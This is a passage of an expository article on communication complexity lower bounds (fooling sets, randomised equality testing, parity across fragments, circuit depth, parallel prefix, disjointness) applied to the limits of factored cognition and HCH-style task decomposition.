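# Communication complexity lower bounds and the limits of factored computation

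## Split inputs, short messages and how to prove a minimum

Communication complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many bits separate parties must exchange to solve a problem when each holds only part of the input. Factored cognition means solving a problem by splitting it into small tasks for separate workers, each of whom sees little of the whole. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A worker may be a person with fifteen minutes or a single call to a language model. Workers return short answers, which other workers combine into a final result. Because the workers are separate parties who exchange messages, theorems about communication limit what they can do together.

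The idealised form of factored cognition is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may consult a machine that answers any question exactly as that same person would if they also had the machine. The person is therefore consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and the consultations form a tree with the original question at the root. A full definition must specify the person and their surroundings, the time each copy gets, and the kind and length of message that can pass between copies. The basic definition does not limit the tree's depth. If every copy consults two others, a tree with 99 levels below the root contains about 10^30 copies, so nobody proposes to run one with people. The proposal is to train a model to imitate a person who consults an earlier model, and then repeat this, so that each round of training replaces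 one more level of the tree.

People who work on the idea disagree about whether such a tree could answer hard questions. Part of the disagreement is about whether the copies could find the right sub-questions. A copy who does not know the answer may not know what to ask, although a tree of that size could do a great deal of blind search. Communication complexity concerns a different limit. Even if the workers had the best possible decomposition, never made a mistake and could think for as long as they liked, their messages would still be short, and some questions depend on the input in a way that short messages cannot convey. The theory applies most directly to private fragments, where each worker holds one part of the input and the others can learn about it only through messages. Shared input, where any worker may look up any part but can read only a limited amount, has different limits.

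### Yao's two-party model

Yao introduced the basic model in 1979 in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*. Two people, one who knows an integer i and another who knows an integer j, want to determine a yes-or-no value f(i, j). They take turns sending each other one bit at a time, and Yao asked for the smallest number of bits with which any algorithm succeeds. Later authors call the two people Alice and Bob and usually give each a string of n bits, x for Alice and y for Bob. Both know f, but neither knows anything about the other's string.

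A protocol is a rule, fixed before the strings arrive, that determines who sends the next bit, which bit it is, and when to stop. Each bit may depend only on the sender's own string and the bits already sent. The sequence of bits sent in one run is the transcript. We measure a protocol by the number of bits it uses on its worst input, and the communication complexity of f is the smallest such number among protocols that give the right answer on every input. When the exchange stops, at least one of the two parties must know f(x, y), and one more bit would tell the other.

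Hromkovic (1997), in *Communication Complexity and Parallel Computing*, describes the parties in this model as two computers with unlimited power and counts only the total length of their messages. Assuming unlimited power makes impossibility results stronger. If two parties who can compute anything need a thousand bits, then two people or two language models, whose power is limited, need at least a thousand.

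Alice can always send x in full, so n bits are enough for any f. Proving a minimum, which computer scientists call a lower bound, is harder. Braverman (2022), in *Communication and information complexity*, explains that this is because one has to rule out every method, whereas showing that a task is possible takes only one. In his example of sorting, a list of n items has n! possible orders. In the worst case, each comparison of two items rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so every sorting method needs at least log₂ n! comparisons. The proofs below similarly count the situations that the messages must tell apart.

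Most hardness results in computer science rest on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Lower bounds on communication need no such assumption, which is one reason Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, recommends them to algorithm designers. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* proves Yao's conjecture that finding the minimum communication for an arbitrary function is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, then, no fast general procedure can find the minimum, and researchers have to prove lower bounds one function at a time.

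### Counting residual functions

In the simplest case, one worker sends a single message to a combiner who knows all the rest of the input. Yao's first example, deciding whether i + j is odd or even, fits this case if the worker holds i and the combiner holds j. As Yao notes, one bit indicating whether i is odd is enough for the combiner to finish, and no shorter message could work, regardless of the size of i.

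Each possible value of the worker's fragment x defines a function of y alone, called the residual function of x, which maps each y to f(x, y). Parity has only two residual functions, "the parity of y" and "the opposite of the parity of y", however long x is, so one bit is enough to identify the right one. Other functions can have more residual functions and need more bits. The counting rule is that the worker must send at least log₂ R bits, where R is the number of different residual functions over all possible x.

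For the proof, suppose the worker uses fewer than R different messages. By the pigeonhole principle, two fragments x and x′ with different residual functions must lead to the same message. Since their residual functions differ, f(x, y) and f(x′, y) differ for some y. A combiner holding that y gets the same message for x and x′, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them. The worker therefore needs at least R messages, and b bits can encode only 2^b.

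The rule is also exact, because the worker and combiner can number the residual functions in advance and the worker can then send the number, which takes log₂ R bits, rounded up. This count assumes that messages have a fixed length. If the worker could choose between sending a message and staying silent, or between long and short messages, that choice would also carry information and would have to be counted.

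Engineers use the same count for networks of sensors that report up a tree to one collector. They treat everything below the link from a node to its parent as a single fragment, and the rule then gives a minimum for that link. *Optimal Function Computation in Directed and Undirected Graphs* (2011) establishes that the exact worst-case minimum on each link is the logarithm of the number of classes, rounded up. According to *Fundamentals of Large Sensor Networks* (2009), one coding scheme reaches the minimum on all links at once. Sending less on the lower links does not require sending more higher up, because exchanging a child's data for other data with the same residual function never changes the final answer. Each child can therefore report just its residual function, and the parent can use those reports and its own data to work out the residual function to pass on.

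All this holds for messages that flow one way. Once the combiner may ask questions back, the count can overstate the cost enormously. Roughgarden gives an example with a network of n vertices that both parties know. Alice holds a set of vertices that all have links to each other, Bob holds a set in which no two have a link, and they want to know whether the sets share a vertex (they can share at most one). A single message from Alice needs a number of bits proportional to n. In conversation they proceed as follows:

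- If Alice has a vertex with links to fewer than half of the network, she names it, which takes about log₂ n bits. Bob replies whether he has it too. If he does not, they discard everything except that vertex and its neighbours, which keeps all of Alice's set and at most half of the network.
- If Alice has no such vertex, Bob names one of his with links to at least half of the network, if he has one. Alice replies, and if she does not have it they keep only that vertex and its non-neighbours, which include all of Bob's set.
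- If neither can name a vertex, all of Alice's have many links and all of Bob's have few, so the sets have nothing in common.

Each pass halves the network, so about log₂ n passes of about log₂ n bits each suffice. For a million vertices, that is a few hundred bits. Proving a minimum for conversations therefore requires a different argument from the one-message count. The standard example is equality, discussed below.

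### From a tree of workers to two parties

HCH has many workers and the model has two. A cut connects them by dividing the workers into two sides. Alice gets all the fragments on one side, Bob gets all the fragments on the other, and together they simulate the whole computation. Alice simulates every worker on her side, so messages between those workers require no communication with Bob. Bob does the same on his side. They need to send bits only when a worker on one side sends a message to a worker on the other, and since both know the protocol, they know whose message comes next. At the end they have the answer to f.

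Alice and Bob have turned the tree into a two-party protocol in which they exchange only the bits that cross the cut, so the number of those bits is at least the two-party communication complexity of f for this division of the input. If m messages of at most b bits each cross the cut, then m × b is at least that complexity. These messages include both the questions a parent sends down to a child and the answers that come up. Workers who hold no fragment, such as a root that only combines answers, can go on either side, and the bound is strongest when they are placed so that as few links as possible cross the cut.

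The inequality holds for any number of workers, because adding workers on either side, or adding levels, does not change the number of bits across the cut. It also holds for networks that are not trees, though it is less precise there. *Comments on Cut-Set Bounds on Network Function Computation* (2015) proves that in any network whose links each carry one bit at a time, the rate at which the network can evaluate a function is at most the number of links in the cut divided by log₂ of the number of input classes that must be distinguished across the cut. *Improved Upper Bound on the Network Function Computing Capacity* (2017) reports that a bound of this type is tight for trees, even with several parallel links between neighbours. When workers can report along several routes, even the best cut may give a bound above the rate any protocol can achieve, though *Fundamentals of Large Sensor Networks*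 lists parity, maximum and minimum as functions for which the cut bound remains exact.

Every such bound applies to a function under a particular division of its input. Hromkovic therefore distinguishes the complexity for a fixed partition from the smallest complexity over all balanced partitions. The designer of a decomposition can usually influence how the input is divided, so high complexity under one partition may only mean that the designer chose a bad partition.

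### Equality and the fooling set

Alice and Bob each hold a text of n bits and want to know whether the texts are identical. If Alice sends a single message, the residual count determines how many bits it needs. Each of the 2^n possible texts x has a different residual function, "is y the same as x?", so Alice must send n bits. This leaves open whether a two-way conversation would need fewer.

When n = 3, there are eight texts, from 000 to 111, and so eight input pairs on which the answer is yes, from (000, 000) to (111, 111). Suppose a protocol never uses more than two bits. Two bits allow at most four transcripts, so at least two of the eight pairs produce the same transcript. Say these are (010, 010) and (011, 011), and now suppose Alice has 010 and Bob has 011. If Alice sends the first bit, it depends only on her text, so it is the bit she would send in the (010, 010) run. Bob's reply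 depends on his text and the bit he received, so it is the bit he would send in the (011, 011) run. Those two runs have the same transcript, so the mixed pair produces it too. If Bob goes first, the same reasoning applies with the names exchanged. Whoever announces the answer has the same text and has seen the same bits as in one of those runs, and so announces "equal". But the texts differ, so the protocol is wrong, and three bits are the minimum.

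Nothing in the argument depends on the number three. For general n there are 2^n pairs of the form (x, x). If two of them, (x, x) and (x′, x′), shared a transcript, the pair (x, x′) would produce it too, bit by bit, and the parties would wrongly conclude that x and x′ are equal. So the 2^n pairs need 2^n different transcripts. A protocol of cost c has at most 2^c, hence c is at least n. Sending the whole text is the best that deterministic parties can do. (If the answer itself must appear in the transcript, the minimum rises to n + 1, because at least one more transcript has to end in "not equal".)

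The step in which two runs combine into a third has a general form. The function can be written as a table with a row for each x and a column for each y; for equality, this table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. A rectangle is the set of all cells where a chosen set of rows meets a chosen set of columns. Neither the rows nor the columns need to be adjacent. Each bit from Alice narrows down only the rows consistent with the transcript, and each bit from Bob narrows down only the columns, so the input pairs that lead to any one transcript form a rectangle. If the protocol is correct and the transcript includes the answer, all cells in that rectangle have the same value.

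Roughgarden works through this for two-bit texts. Alice sends her first bit. If Bob's first bit differs, he answers "not equal" and the protocol ends. Otherwise he sends the same bit back, Alice sends her second bit, and Bob announces the answer. The 16 input pairs produce ten transcripts. Two are the early stops, which each cover four unequal pairs, and the other eight cover one pair each. A rectangle containing only 1s can't be larger than one cell here, because any rectangle with two 1s also contains at least two 0s.

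A fooling set is a collection of input pairs that all have the same answer, chosen so that for any two of them, (x, y) and (x′, y′), at least one of the mixtures (x, y′) and (x′, y) has the opposite answer. No two members can share a transcript, so the communication complexity is at least log₂ of the size of the set. The pairs (x, x) form a fooling set for equality and, when x and y are numbers, for deciding whether x is at least as large as y, so both problems require at least n bits.

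The cut argument applies this result to a tree of workers. Suppose the workers under the left half of the tree hold a million-bit text, those under the right half hold another, and the root must determine whether the texts are the same. A cut around the left half crosses a single link, and a million bits have to pass over it. If a message holds 1,000 bits, that takes at least 1,000 messages, no matter how many workers there are on either side. If the designer instead gives each worker matching passages from both texts, the worker can compare them and report one bit, "same" or "different", and every combiner above passes on one bit. Testing equality takes a lot of communication only when the decomposition separates the things that have to be compared.

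The same bound applies to a single reader who reads both texts in order and takes notes, because Alice can read the left text and hand her notes to Bob, who then reads the right text. Roughgarden uses this simulation to bound the memory of programs that read long streams of data. One pass through two texts of n bits each requires n bits of notes. In p passes the notes change hands 2p − 1 times, so they must be at least n/(2p − 1) bits long. For example, ten passes over two texts of a million bits each require more than 50,000 bits of notes.

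### Random parities

So far every protocol has had to be right every time. Yao noticed in 1979 that allowing a small chance of error greatly reduces the communication needed to test equality. In a randomised protocol, the parties may toss coins, which is equivalent to drawing at random from a collection of deterministic protocols. Usually, the protocol must give the right answer with at least some stated probability for every input pair. This probability comes from the coins alone, with no assumption that the inputs are random or typical.

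For equality, let Alice and Bob see the same random string r of n bits. Alice looks at the positions of her text where r has a 1 and sends the parity of her bits there, which is whether they contain an odd or an even number of 1s. Bob compares this with the parity of his own text over the same positions. The parities always agree if the texts are equal, and disagree with probability exactly one half if the texts differ. To see why, pick a position where the texts differ and suppose r's bit there is chosen last. A 0 leaves both parities unchanged, and a 1 flips only the parity of the text that has a 1 there. So whatever the parities were before, exactly one of the two equally likely values of that bit makes them differ.

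For example, 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third position. The random string 0110 selects the second and third positions, where the parities are 1 and 0, so Bob detects the difference. The string 1101 skips the third position, so both parities are 0 and Bob misses the difference.

With t independent random strings and t parities, the chance that Bob misses a real difference is 2^-t. Twenty bits reduce it to 1 in 1,048,576, however long the texts are. No protocol can do much better, because Mande and de Wolf (2021) show in *Tight Bounds for the Randomized and Quantum Communication Complexities of Equality* that testing equality with error ε and shared coins requires log₂(1/ε) bits, up to a constant number of bits.

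This is consistent with the fooling-set bound, which applies only to protocols that are right on every pair of inputs. The cut argument still works if randomised complexity replaces deterministic complexity, so two halves of a tree can compare million-bit texts with 20 bits across the cut and a small risk of error, if they share random coins.

A fixed summary gives no such guarantee. Suppose every worker reduces a text to 20 bits by the same rule, such as taking the first 20 bits or computing 20 parities over positions chosen in advance. There are 2^1000 texts of 1,000 bits but only 2^20 summaries, about a million, so at least 2^980 texts must share the same summary. The comparison fails on any two different texts from that group, however many times it is repeated. The fixed rule does well on most pairs, and a user who meets only ordinary texts may never notice a problem. But the guarantee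 of random parities holds for each pair, including one that an opponent picked with full knowledge of the method, as long as the opponent chose before the coins were flipped. Roughgarden remarks that in practice a hash function published in advance can sometimes replace the shared coins, or one party can choose a hash function at random and send a description of it.

### Shared and private coins

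The 20-bit protocol assumes that both parties can see the same random strings without any communication. Theorists call this shared randomness public coins. With private coins, each party tosses its own, and the other learns the results only through messages. If Alice had to send Bob twenty random strings of n bits, she would send twenty times as many bits as the text itself contains.

She can do far better, because a theorem that Newman published in 1991 implies that private-coin protocols need only about log₂ n more bits than public-coin ones. Mande and de Wolf prove a sharper form in a few lines. They start from a public-coin protocol with error ε and draw a list of 6n/ε random strings, each long enough for one complete run. For a given pair (x, y), the expected number of strings that lead to a wrong answer is at most 6n, and the probability that as many as 12n do so is below 2^-2n. There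 are 2^2n pairs, so the probability that the list is that bad for any of them is below 1. Some list must therefore exist in which, for every pair, at most a fraction 2ε of the strings lead to a wrong answer. Alice and Bob agree on such a list before they receive their texts. Then Alice picks an entry at random and sends its number, and they run the protocol as if that entry had come from public coins.

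The list is fixed, as the summaries above were, but Alice and Bob are protected because she picks the entry after the texts are in place. Li, Lavasani and Shakerinava (2024), in *Newman's theorem via Carathéodory*, reach the same conclusion using geometry. They treat each deterministic protocol as a vector of answers and a randomised protocol as a weighted average of such vectors. The approximate form of Carathéodory's theorem then gives an average over a short list that is close to the original average, and again Alice only has to name an entry.

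Mande and de Wolf show that equality takes at most log₂(n/ε²) + 4 bits with private coins, which nearly matches the best lower bound. For texts of a million bits and an error of one in a million, this is about 64 bits, compared with 20 with public coins and a million without coins. In an HCH tree, the agreed list could be part of the instructions that all copies share, and the root could include the entry's number in its questions.

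### What one message costs

The residual count also gives the message length needed for other common questions. Suppose a worker holds a fragment of s items and sends one message to a combiner who knows the rest. For the maximum of numbers between 1 and V, the worker sends the largest number in the fragment. Two fragments with different maxima have different residual functions, because all the other numbers might be 1, so there are V residual functions. For the count of 1s among bits, the worker sends a number from 0 to s. For equality, the fragment is one of the two texts, of length s, and the worker has to send all of it. Parity needs the shortest message, a single bit, but every fragment still has to report.

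Public coins would substantially lower only the equality entry, to 20 bits at an error of about one in a million. The entries for the maximum and the count would not fall much. If the rest of the input is all 1s for the maximum, or all 0s for the count, the final answer is exactly the number that the worker had to send, and a randomized protocol can't convey an arbitrary number in many fewer bits than it takes to write down.

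| Question | Different residual functions | Bits in one message, no error allowed | For s = 1,000 (and V = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum of numbers from 1 to V | V | log₂ V, rounded up | 10 |
| Count of 1s | s + 1 | log₂(s + 1), rounded up | 10 |
| Equality with another text of s bits | 2^s | s | 1,000 |

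## Parity: one-bit reports from every fragment

Although changing any single bit of a string changes its parity, workers who each hold part of the string need to send only one bit each, as the residual count above established. Each worker reports whether its fragment's parity is odd or even, and a combiner takes the parity of those reports. If 1,000 workers hold 1,000 bits each, they can compute the parity of a million bits with 1,000 bits of messages. Unlike for equality, the way the designer divides the input doesn't matter, even if neighbouring bits go to different workers, because the parity of the whole is always the parity of the fragments' parities.

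The mistaken belief may come from inner product, discussed below, which asks for the parity of the matches between two fragments and does need long messages. It may also come from circuit complexity, where parity is the standard example of a function that is hard to compute in few steps. That hardness depends on the number of reports, the number of levels and what the combiners can do with the reports, not on the length of each message.

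### No fragment can be left out

Suppose a protocol reaches an answer on some input without any message from one of the workers. Flipping one bit in that worker's fragment changes the right answer, but the other workers still hold the same fragments, so they send the same messages and the combiner gives the same answer. The protocol is therefore wrong on one of the two inputs. This argument works for every input, not just the worst one, however much the other workers communicate with each other. If w workers hold the fragments and the combiner holds none, they need at least w bits, which is what the one-bit protocol uses.

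Knowing only part of the input doesn't help the combiner guess the parity. If the million bits are fair coin flips and the combiner knows 999,999 of them, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total is equally likely to be odd or even. The combiner's guess is right half the time, as it would be with no reports at all.

Many other questions can be answered, at least approximately, from only some of the fragments. A single positive report settles whether any fragment contains a 1, and when 1% of a large number of fragments contain one, a combiner who asks in random order needs about 100 reports on average to find it. A random sample of 1,000 bits usually estimates the share of 1s among a million bits to within three percentage points. Skipping a few fragments removes all accuracy for parity, which may surprise a designer who is used to questions where it removes only a little.

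### Fan-in and depth

A combiner that can read every report could finish in one level. If each combiner can read only s one-bit messages, a combiner at the first level depends on at most s fragments, one at the second level on at most s², and one at level r on at most s^r. Parity depends on all w fragments, so s^r must be at least w, and the depth is at least log_s w, rounded up. With 1,000 fragments and s = 10, that means three levels, with 100, ten and one combiners. A million fragments need six levels, or three if s is 100.

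This argument assumes that each combiner receives messages from the same senders whatever the input. *Shuffles and Circuits (On Lower Bounds for Modern Parallel Computation)* (Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang, 2018) shows that the argument can fail if workers choose when and to whom they send. In its example, the task is to decide whether three bits are not all equal. Three workers read the pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₂, x₃) and (x₃, x₁). Each sends a 1 to the same combiner if its pair is a 0 followed by a 1, and otherwise sends nothing. Exactly one worker sends a message if the bits are not all equal, and none does if they are. The combiner therefore needs room for only one message, yet it gets information from all three workers, because not sending also conveys information about a pair. Nesting this construction computes a function of nine bits in three rounds with a fan-in of two, whereas three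 levels of fan-in two with fixed senders can cover only eight bits.

### The bound from polynomial degree

To find out whether silence could also speed up parity, Roughgarden and his co-authors use a model that covers MapReduce and similar systems for processing large data sets. Machines compute in rounds and exchange messages between rounds. There can be any number of machines, each can compute anything and send to any other, and the only restriction is that a machine receives at most s bits per round. The paper proves that any yes-or-no function the machines can compute in r rounds equals a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most s^r. (The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term.) The proof builds the polynomial round by round:

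- For an input bit x, the polynomial x is 1 when the bit is 1, and 1 − x is 1 when the bit is 0. Both have degree 1.
- A machine has s slots, and each slot receives one bit or nothing. For the event "this slot receives a 1", add up the polynomials for all the situations in which some earlier machine would send that 1. At most one of these situations can occur, so the sum is always 0 or 1, and adding does not raise the degree. The polynomial for silence is 1 minus the polynomials for receiving a 0 and receiving a 1.
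- What the machine knows is the content of all s slots together. The polynomial for one particular combination is the product of s slot polynomials, so its degree is at most s times theirs.

Each round thus multiplies the degree by at most s, even when some machines send nothing. For two bits, the parity polynomial is x + y − 2xy. For n bits it is (1 − (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2xₙ))/2, since each factor is −1 if its bit is 1 and +1 if its bit is 0. When multiplied out, it contains a term with all n variables. Because x² = x when x is 0 or 1, any polynomial for parity can be rewritten without squared variables, and this never raises its degree. Only one such polynomial computes parity, so none of lower degree can. Parity therefore has degree n, s^r must be at least n, and the machines need at least log_s n rounds. The simpler bound fails for the "not all equal" function because its polynomial,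 x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃, has degree 2 although the function depends on three bits.

Randomness does not help with parity either. For a randomised computation that errs at most a third of the time, Roughgarden and colleagues obtain a polynomial that gives the probability of answering "odd", so it is within 1/3 of the correct value on every input. Suppose its degree is below n. Sum its values over all inputs with an even number of 1s and subtract its values over all the others. Each term lacks at least one variable, and flipping that variable changes the input's parity but not the term's value, so the terms cancel and the result is 0. For parity itself, the same calculation gives −2^(n−1). Errors of at most 1/3 on each of 2^n inputs can change the result by at most 2^n/3, which is less than 2^(n−1), so the degree must be n.

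The functions "any" and "all" also have degree n and need the same number of rounds, so this bound is not specific to parity. It is also modest when machines can read many bits, requiring only two rounds if each machine reads √n bits (a million bits of a trillion-bit input). No better bound is possible with unlimited machines, because they can compute any function in log_s n rounds. Each of the 2^n possible inputs gets its own tree of machines, which checks whether it is the actual input. With a more realistic number of machines, proving a substantially better bound for any efficiently solvable problem would resolve a notorious open question about circuits of logarithmic depth. Nanongkai and Scquizzato (2020) report in *Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations* that researchers who argue for more rounds in this setting have had to rely on conjectures,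 such as that it is hard to tell one long cycle from two shorter ones.

### Combiners that can only say "any" or "all"

In the bounds so far, a combiner could compute anything from its messages. Now suppose it can read any number of reports but can output only whether at least one is positive, or only whether all are. Some review procedures work this way, with a manager passing on a flag if anyone below raised one, or signing off if everyone below did. Circuit theorists call these two kinds of combiner OR and AND gates, and they also allow input bits to be negated.

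A two-level circuit needs exponentially many gates to compute parity. In one form of this circuit, the top gate is an OR and the lower gates are ANDs. If a lower gate did not depend on some bit, it would accept both a string with an odd number of 1s and the even string that differs from it only in that bit. Each lower gate must therefore check all n bits and can accept only one string, so the circuit needs one lower gate for each of the 2^(n−1) odd strings. For three bits, these are 001, 010, 100 and 111.

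More levels reduce the number of gates needed, though it stays exponential for any fixed depth. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, first proved that polynomial size is not enough, and Yao proved the first exponential bound. Hastad, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, showed that for large enough n no circuit of depth d can compute parity with 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where c = (1/10)^(d/(d−1)) lies between 1/100 and 1/10. This bound is close to the best possible, since circuits of depth d and size n·2^(n^(1/(d−1))) can compute parity. For example, a depth-three circuit for a million bits can be built by splitting them into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, using a two-level circuit for each block and another for the block parities, and merging the two adjacent layers of the same type.

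In *Lower bounds for constant-depth circuits*, Beame (2008) proves a version with simpler constants, in which the size is at least 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/17). For a million bits at depth three, this is about 5 × 10^17 gates. At depth four the formula gives only about 60 gates, fewer than the number of input bits, while the known construction uses more than 10^36. So at this input size, the bound is informative only for very shallow circuits.

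The proofs use random restrictions, which fix most of the input bits by coin flips and leave a small random selection free. An "any" gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 1, and an "all" gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, so both become constant. Parity does not simplify this way, because it becomes the parity of the free bits or its opposite. Hastad's main lemma shows that after a random restriction, an "all" gate over small "any" gates can be rewritten as an "any" gate over small "all" gates, except with exponentially small probability.

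The lemma implies that no depth-three circuit can compute the parity of a million bits if its lowest gates each read at most 100 bits and it has at most 2^100 gates above them. A random restriction that leaves each bit free with probability 1/1,000 leaves about 1,000 free bits. If the top gate is "any", the middle gates are "all" and the lowest gates are "any", the lemma's failure probability is small enough that some restriction leaves at least 1,000 bits free and lets every middle gate be rewritten as an "any" of "all" gates that each read fewer than 100 bits. The new "any" gates can merge with the top gate, which leaves a depth-two circuit whose lowest gates each read fewer than 100 bits. But the lowest gates of a depth-two circuit for the parity of 1,000 bits must read all 1,000, which is a contradiction. For deeper circuits, the same step removes one level at a time, and a preliminary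 restriction deals with lowest gates that read too many bits.

Circuits of fixed depth need exponential size to compute parity, but deeper circuits can be much smaller. Two bits have odd parity if the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, and checking this takes a few gates in two levels. Combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on gives a circuit for a million bits with about 40 levels and a few million gates. Hastad's bound implies that polynomial-size circuits need a depth of roughly log n / log log n, and polynomial-size circuits of that depth exist.

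It also results from the limited set of operations the combiners can perform. If they can test whether at least j of their inputs are 1, two levels and n + 1 gates are enough to compute parity: n gates test for at least 1, at least 2 and so on up to n, and the top gate subtracts the even-numbered tests from the odd-numbered ones. Beame explains that constant-depth circuits for parity remain exponentially large even with added gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by 3, or by any other single odd prime. These bounds apply to a decomposition whose aggregation rule is fixed in advance as "any" or "all", but not to a person or language model who can tell whether a handful of reports contains an odd number of 1s.

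### Errors in the reports

Suppose each of m one-bit reports is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Each wrong report flips the parity, so the final answer is right exactly when the number of errors is even. Let each correct report score +1 and each wrong one −1. The average score of one report is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. The product of all m scores is +1 if the number of errors is even and −1 if it is odd, and because the errors are independent, its average is (1 − 2e)^m. This average equals the probability of an even number of errors minus the probability of an odd number. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the answer is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)^m)/2.

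| Reports | 1% error each | 0.1% error each | 0.01% error each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 56.6% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.8% | 90.9% |

With 100 reports that are each 99% reliable, the answer is hardly better than a coin flip. To be right 90% of the time with 1,000 reports, the workers can make only about one error per 9,000 reports.

Combiners send reports too, and a mistake at any level inverts the answer. The tree with 1,000 fragments and a fan-in of 10 has 111 combiners, so 1,111 reports could be wrong. With a fan-in of two, it would have 999 combiners, and 1,999 reports could be wrong. A larger fan-in is therefore safer, as long as a combiner that reads ten reports is not much less reliable than one that reads two.

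Repetition helps if the errors are independent. If three workers examine each fragment and the combiner takes the majority of their reports, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, and the answer from 100 fragments is right 97% of the time. If the three workers tend to make the same mistake on the same fragment, as copies of one person or model may well, the gain is smaller, and it disappears if their mistakes always coincide.

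### Running totals

Sometimes each worker needs to know the parity of everything up to and including its own position. The obvious method is a chain in which each worker adds its own bit to the running parity and passes it on, which takes w − 1 steps. Harris, Sengupta and Owens (2007), in *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA*, cite Blelloch's description of running totals as a computation that looks sequential but has an efficient parallel method. The method sends one set of reports up a tree and another set down. Suppose eight workers hold the bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0:

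1. Four combiners compute the parity of each pair: 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Two combiners compute the parity of each half: 1, 0.
3. The root combines these into 1, so the string has an odd number of 1s.
4. The root tells each half the parity of everything to its left. The left half has nothing to its left and receives 0, and the right half receives 1.
5. Each half does the same for its pairs. A left-hand pair receives the bit that its half received, and a right-hand pair receives that bit combined with the parity of the pair beside it. The pairs receive 0, 1, 1, 0.
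6. Each pair does the same for its workers, who receive 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.
7. Each worker combines what it received with its own bit, which gives the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

The tree has 14 links and sends one bit each way on each, so it uses 28 bits where the chain uses seven, but its number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. With 1,024 workers, messages travel up ten levels and back down ten, while the chain takes 1,023 steps. MIT's *Parallel Prefix* (2004), a set of lecture notes, adds that when items far outnumber workers, each worker should take one contiguous block, so 32 workers with 32,000 numbers would take 1,000 each. Each worker computes its block's running totals alone, the tree combines only the block totals, and each worker then adjusts its own results.

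The same method works for any associative operation, meaning one whose result does not depend on how the items are grouped as long as their order stays the same. This includes any process that moves between a fixed number of states. Ladner and Fischer's *Parallel Prefix Computation* treats each item as a map that gives the next state for every current state. A worker can combine the maps of all the items in its fragment into one map without knowing the state in which the fragment begins. For a light switch that items can flip, leave alone, turn on or turn off, there are four such maps, so a report takes two bits however long the fragment is.

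Ladner and Fischer's main example is the carry in adding two binary numbers. A column with two 1s always produces a carry, a column with two 0s never does, and a column with one of each passes on the carry, if any, from the column to its right. Any block of columns also behaves in one of these three ways. They prove that a tree-like circuit can compute all the running results for n items in log₂ n levels, rounded up, with fewer than 4n combining operations.

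Message size depends on the number of states. A process with q states has at most q^q maps from states to states, so a report takes at most q·log₂ q bits, or 12 bits for five states after rounding up. For a million states, a report could take 20 million bits, and the method loses its advantage for fragments shorter than the report. One process with many states is pointer chasing, discussed below, which looks up entry after entry in a long table.

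### Majority and counting

Counting the 1s needs only slightly longer messages than parity. With 1,000 fragments of 1,000 bits and a fan-in of 10, each worker sends 10 bits, each first-level combiner sends 14 and each second-level combiner sends 17. Majority (whether more than half of the bits are 1s) has a one-bit answer but needs messages as long as the count does. For each possible number of 1s in a fragment, the rest of the input must contain a different minimum number of 1s to make a majority, so a fragment of s bits has s + 1 residual functions, provided it is no more than half of the input.

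One-bit reports of each fragment's majority are not enough to compute the majority of the whole input. If three workers hold 110, 110 and 000, two of them report a majority of 1s, although only four of the nine bits are 1s. With parity, combining the fragments' parities always gives the parity of the whole input. The two functions are still equally hard for "any" and "all" combiners, since Hastad proves the same exponential lower bound for both at constant depth.

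Noise affects majority and parity very differently. If 60 of 100 one-bit fragments hold a 1 and each report has a 1% chance of error, the reported majority is wrong less than once in a billion times, because at least ten of the 60 would have to be misreported. The reported count is typically off by about one, which is enough to reverse the parity, because parity is the last binary digit of the count.

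## Disjointness and inner product: matching items across fragments

Suppose two reviewers, Alice and Bob, each hold half of a contract and must say whether any clause in one half conflicts with a clause in the other. Both have the same list of n possible terms, such as "the buyer pays before delivery". Alice marks a term with a 1 if her half requires it, and Bob marks it with a 1 if his half forbids it. The halves conflict if both reviewers have marked the same term. One-bit reports were enough for parity because each worker could summarise a fragment without knowing about the others. Here, a mark matters only if the other reviewer has marked the same term, and neither reviewer knows which terms the other has marked.

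Disjointness is the problem of deciding whether the set of terms Alice marked and the set Bob marked have no term in common. Inner product mod 2 is the problem of deciding whether the number of terms they both marked is odd or even. If Alice has 1101 and Bob has 0111, both marked the second and fourth terms, so the sets are not disjoint and the inner product is 0. A reviewer would normally care about disjointness. Inner product is the harder problem, and it is easy to confuse with plain parity.

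### Disjointness without errors

Every set S of terms is disjoint from its complement, the set of all terms not in S, so pairing each set with its complement gives 2^n disjoint pairs. If two sets S and T differ, one of them contains a term that the other lacks. If S contains that term, S shares it with the complement of T; otherwise, T shares it with the complement of S. At least one of these mixed pairs is therefore not disjoint, so the original pairs are a fooling set and Alice and Bob need at least n bits, as they did for equality.

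### Why random coins save so little

Random coins reduced the communication for equality from a million bits to 20, because a single difference between two texts changes half of all possible parities. A single conflict in disjointness has no such effect. If only one of 10,000 terms has both marks, Alice and Bob would find it 2% of the time by checking 200 terms at random.

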